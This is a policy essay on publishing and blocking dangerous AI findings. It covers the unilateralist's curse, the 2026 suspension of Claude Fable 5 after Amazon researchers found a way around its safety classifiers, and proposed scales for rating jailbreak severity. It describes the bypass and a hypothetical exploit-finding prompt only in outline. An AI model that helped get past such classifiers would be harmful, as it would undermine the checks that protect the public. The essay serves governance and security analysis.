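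A government may have intelligence about attackers that nobody else has, and it can force people to comply with its decisions. Its officials are likely to be blamed if they allow something that later causes a disaster, but few people notice the benefits lost when they block something. Secrecy also lets them avoid defending weak evidence. Courts and legislatures can overrule them, but usually only after weeks or months.

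### The unilateralist's curse

If everyone who holds a dangerous finding is free to decide whether to publish it, the chance that someone will publish grows with the number of holders, even if all of them are careful and well-meaning. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten groups hold the same dangerous finding, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe and publishing it. The chance that all ten judge it correctly is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35 percent, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65 percent. For N groups that each have a chance *p* of making the mistake, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>N</sup>.

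With three groups, the joint risk is 27 percent. The curse is therefore mild for results that only the few richest laboratories can produce, and it gets worse as others catch up. For ten groups to reduce their joint risk to 10 percent, each would have to cut its chance of error to about 1 percent.

The same arithmetic applies when any one party can block publication. If ten reviewers must all approve a safe and useful finding, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it dangerous, there is a 65 percent chance that the public never sees it. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the veto in the United Nations Security Council, where one permanent member can stop a resolution that all the others support.

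| Rule for ten judges | Chance of publishing a dangerous finding | Chance of blocking a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one can publish | 65% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Any one can block | 1 in 10 billion | 65% |
| Six must agree to publish | About 1 in 7,000 | About 1 in 600 |

The vote looks far better than either extreme, but the table exaggerates its advantage because the figures depend on the judges making independent mistakes. If all ten rely on the same wrong estimate of how hard a virus is to grow, they will make the same mistake, and counting their votes won't correct it.

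Holding a vote is also difficult because the groups may not know about each other, and telling them about a finding may itself be the disclosure in dispute. Bostrom and colleagues therefore propose a "principle of conformity" that people can follow without meeting. Anyone who could act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, by enough that the group as a whole no longer acts too often. The principle applies equally to vetoes.

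In one simple model, the true value of publishing and each judge's error both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A lone judge should publish if the estimated value is above zero. With two judges, each should publish only if their own estimate is at least 0.54, and with four, the threshold rises to 1. A group that suspects three others have the same finding should therefore publish only if it expects a clear benefit, even if it trusts its own analysis.

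Connor Leahy's decision not to release a copy of GPT-2 fits the principle of conformity, since he deferred to people who had thought about the danger for longer. But conformity works only if nearly everyone practices it, and his restraint made little practical difference because two Brown students published their own copy ten weeks later. The model also assumes that everyone acts for the common good and is as likely to overestimate the danger as to underestimate it. A company that profits from publishing, or from staying silent, will tend to err in that direction.

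### The Fable 5 suspension

In June 2026 one government department blocked a model that its developer, and apparently other officials, had considered safe enough to release. Anthropic had launched the model, Claude Fable 5, on June 9 as the public version of Mythos 5, with classifiers to block dangerous requests. The government had helped test it before the launch and approved its release, according to a person close to the company quoted in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

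Amazon researchers then found a way around some of the safeguards. They told Anthropic and described the method in a report that Amazon has not published. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about another subject. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

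Amazon's motives are unclear. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose money from a shutdown, which suggests its worry was sincere. Jassy also told Bessent that he was concerned about the cyber abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies. He may not have expected officials to act against only one.

On June 12 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone. It was the first time the US government had used export controls to stop a commercial AI model that the public was already using.

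### The government's account

Officials gave several reasons, and they don't all call for the same evidence. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said the government then issued the control "reluctantly". Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his view that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is bound to be serious.

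This argument has some force. Anthropic had said that models like Mythos were too dangerous for general release, and Fable differed from Mythos only in its safeguards. A flaw in the safeguards could matter even if the first people to exploit it found nothing remarkable, because others might get further.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a different reason in the letter. He feared that military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia might use the models. The press also reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had already gained access. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, relays Anthropic's reply that the White House had not raised Chinese access in its talks with the company. Outsiders can't assess such a suspicion without seeing the intelligence, whereas experts can test whether a jailbreak is serious by trying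 it.

Personal trust mattered too. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that the government would not have acted if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Another unnamed source in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) thought the solution might simply be an "attitude fix". The company's attitude is not evidence of how dangerous the finding was, although it may be reasonable to distrust a company that brushes off a warning.

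The head of the department's export control bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He testified that it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). When a representative asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department. He confirmed that no other agencies had reviewed the decision, and said the law didn't require them to.

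### Anthropic's account

Anthropic objected to both the procedure and the evidence. An Anthropic source said the company got a call at 1 p.m. on June 12 giving it 90 minutes to take the models down because of an unspecified national security threat. An official said the two sides had already been talking for hours. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, says the government's letter gave no details of the concern and the company had received only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak.

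The company did not claim that its safeguards were perfect, and doubted that any developer could make perfect ones. It argued that recalling a model whenever someone found a narrow bypass would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the company considered the Amazon finding minor because the bypass reached only the safety margin around dangerous requests. Anthropic had deliberately created this margin by making its classifiers cautious enough to block some requests that were probably harmless. A jailbreak can get those requests answered without unlocking anything dangerous. A more serious jailbreak unlocks a specific harmful ability, and the most serious kind, a universal jailbreak,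 unlocks a whole range of them.

In the Amazon report, Fable 5 identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested other models and found that weaker ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried could reproduce the exploit code, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. An attacker would therefore have gained almost nothing from Fable 5's results.

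That is strong evidence about what Amazon's researchers got out of the model, but weaker evidence about what someone else might get with the same method. Anthropic also ran the tests itself. But security experts who signed an open letter against the controls also said that other commercial and downloadable models could reproduce the findings, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

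### The outside expert

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, appears to be the only outside expert who read the Amazon report during the dispute. She co-wrote the international standards for disclosing software flaws and sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she concluded that the researchers had not bypassed the guardrails and that the model had done ordinary defensive work, which security staff need from it every day. She called the government's order hasty and misguided.

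Moussouris's account deserves considerable weight, but Anthropic chose her and gave her the report. She told *The Atlantic* that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026), but she had spent years negotiating exemptions for defenders from earlier export controls, so she was likely to be skeptical of new ones. A second reader chosen by the government would have helped. More than 80 security executives and experts signed the open letter, but Moussouris wrote that her fellow signatories had not yet read the report. Their signatures are therefore better evidence of their trust in her and their experience with similar models than of this finding.

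Moussouris predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behavior, and that trying would only make the model worse for defenders. She was about half right. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases, but admitted that it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The fix therefore made the model worse for defenders, even though Anthropic's evidence suggested that the technique had given attackers nothing new.

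### Who could overrule the government?

Nobody outside the administration overruled the Commerce Department during the 18 days the controls lasted. On June 18, four House members from both parties sent the department a letter with twelve questions, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked for the technical evaluations behind the decision, and asked whether officials had tested every model against the same standard and who could restore access. They requested answers by June 26, but their letter couldn't compel the department to respond.

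A company called Legion Legaltech sued on June 23. Its case was plausible, judging by the Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* The department cited a rule about military intelligence users from certain countries but restricted foreigners from every country. It may also have lacked the authority to do so. People who use a model over the internet never receive its weights or code, so it is doubtful that anything has been exported to them.

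The department reversed itself before those arguments could affect the outcome. On June 26 it let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again, saying that talks with the company had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that judgment applied to the old safeguards too, the case for the suspension looks weak.

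The episode resembles the blocking version of the unilateralist's curse. Testers, the company and officials who knew about the launch had let it go ahead, and one department then stopped it without needing anyone else's agreement. The department may still have been right, since a lone objector sometimes knows something the others don't. But a mistaken block is much more likely when any one of many parties can block, so the objector should have to promptly show somebody its evidence.

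The suspension may also discourage people from reporting what they find. Amazon told Anthropic and then the government about a problem, and within two days a product it had invested in was offline worldwide. A company that finds a minor bypass in a partner's model now has a reason not to tell the government. Nolan quotes Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warning that AI laboratories may become less open with the government.

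### Two ways to measure a jailbreak

After the suspension, both sides had reason to want an agreed measure of jailbreak severity. In 2019, Crootof had already noted that some researchers wanted to rate AI systems with DREAD scores, which cover an attack's potential damage, its reliability, its ease, the number of people it affects, and how easily others could discover it. Software security has long used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to rate flaws. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that any security problem nobody can fully solve needs a standard measure of severity, so that organizations know what to deal with first.

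Anthropic proposed four criteria, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models.
- Breadth: how many different targets or types of attack it works on.
- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill someone needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

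Soon after Fable's return, Anthropic published a draft scale based on these criteria, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. According to IT Brief New Zealand, the assessor adds up the four scores, and the highest totals fall into CJS-4. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the result is CJS-0. Assessors may raise the final level if the rubric seems to understate the danger, for example when no fix is likely soon, but they may not lower it.

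Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw then, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have scored high. The same finding today would count as zero capability gain, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed different axes in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), while Fable was still offline. "Universality" is whether the jailbreak works for one prompt, for many in one field, or across several fields. "Depth" is whether it works in a single exchange, a longer conversation, or a long task the model carries out on its own. "Unlocks" is how dangerous the resulting material is, allowing for what people can already get. "Diffusion" is how many people can obtain or reproduce the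 jailbreak.

The two systems overlap a good deal. Capability gain is close to unlocks, breadth to universality, and discoverability to diffusion. Anthropic's scale has no equivalent of depth, although a jailbreak that keeps working throughout a long autonomous task could do far more damage than one that produces a single answer. The CNAS system has no separate measure of how much work an attack takes. It covers fields such as biology, while Anthropic's scale covers only cyberattacks.

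### Scoring one finding on both

Suppose someone posts a prompt on a public forum that gets a chatbot to find and exploit software flaws. The prompt works the first time, takes no skill to use, and succeeds with every type of flaw that testers try. It works only in a single exchange and has no effect on questions about biology or chemistry. In version A of this case, free tools can already find and exploit the same flaws. In version B, no other tool can, and the prompt would greatly speed up expert attackers, with severe consequences.

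| Axis | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: capability gain | 0 | 4, the highest score |
| Anthropic: breadth | Not needed, since scoring has stopped | Highest |
| Anthropic: ease of weaponization | Not needed | Highest |
| Anthropic: discoverability | Not needed | Highest |
| Anthropic: result | CJS-0 | CJS-4 |
| CNAS: universality | Many prompts in one field | Many prompts in one field |
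| CNAS: depth | Single exchange | Single exchange |
| CNAS: unlocks | Low, already available | Severe harm otherwise out of reach |
| CNAS: diffusion | Prompt published openly | Prompt published openly |
| CNAS: result | No formula | No formula |

On Anthropic's scale, the judgment of capability gain alone moves the Amazon finding from the bottom level to the top. This is sensible if assessors can measure capability gain well, because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new is mostly an embarrassment. But the two sides disputed capability gain in June. On Anthropic's test results, the finding would score at or near zero, and Anthropic proposed the scale just after losing its best product for 18 days over that finding. The reasoning behind the scale is sound, but someone other than Anthropic should set the baseline.

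CNAS does not say how to combine its four ratings, so two agencies could give the same ratings and still disagree about what to do. In version A, one official could call for a strong response because the finding is openly published, while another could dismiss it because it enables nothing new. This room for judgment may help with unusual cases.

Neither system directly determines whether a researcher should publish. Anthropic's scale gives a technique zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential and full marks if it is already public, so publishing a jailbreak can raise its severity. A researcher could estimate that increase by scoring the finding twice, once as a secret and once as if everyone knew it, and taking the difference. In version A both scores are CJS-0, so publishing adds no severity on this measure.

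The same test could apply to the Amazon report. If Anthropic is right that the capability gain was negligible, and its new classifier blocks the technique, the report is no longer hazardous enough to justify keeping it from independent experts. Publishing it, perhaps with a few redactions, would let them check whether the government or Anthropic described it more accurately.

### Does a shared scale settle who decides?

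A shared scale mainly gets people arguing about the same question. In June, Anthropic talked about what weaker models could do, while Sacks talked about access to a cyberweapon. With a shared scale, an official who wanted to restrict a model would have to say how much capability it adds, and compared with which tools. Engineers could then test that claim by giving other models the same task. This would be an improvement, and it would also make it harder to treat one company more harshly than its rivals.

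Scoring findings could also reduce the unilateralist's curse by making assessors' opinions easier to combine. Suppose five assessors score a finding's capability gain at 0, 0, 1, 1 and 4. The result is 4 if the most worried assessor decides, 0 if the least worried decides, and 1 if they take the median. They could then ask the assessor who gave a 4 to explain, in case that person noticed something the others missed.

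Someone still has to choose the assessors. Anthropic plans to use the scale to decide how quickly to respond, so the developer stays in charge. The company has promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and to give officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. CNAS would give the main role to CAISI and the National Security Agency, which would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on models from across the industry, rate it, and authorize any public disclosure. Researchers would then need permission to publish from an agency that also has uses for unpatched flaws.

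*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, would have government scientists and security agencies set the hazard levels, modeled on the categories used for nuclear facilities and the safety levels used for biology laboratories. Independent examiners stationed inside the companies would then check the safeguards. The people who set the levels would be separate from the people who apply them, and neither group would work for the developer. This system would be slower to set up, and the agencies would have to keep revising the levels because AI abilities change every few months.

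The industry was still working on its own version in November. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum proposed a system modeled on CVSS that grades capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. If companies adopt it, they will at least be able to compare findings. It can't bind the Commerce Department, which might still limit a model's spread the same evening a company scores a jailbreak CJS-0. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has tools to do this if they don't follow the voluntary process the president set out in June.

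Any procedure therefore needs a rule for what happens while the parties disagree. One option is to let the government restrict a model immediately for a fixed period, such as seven days, if it gives its evidence to assessors whom neither side controls. The restriction would end automatically unless the assessors found a substantial capability gain. In the Fable case, Anthropic said on the first day that other public models could find the same flaws, and independent assessors could probably have checked this claim within a week.
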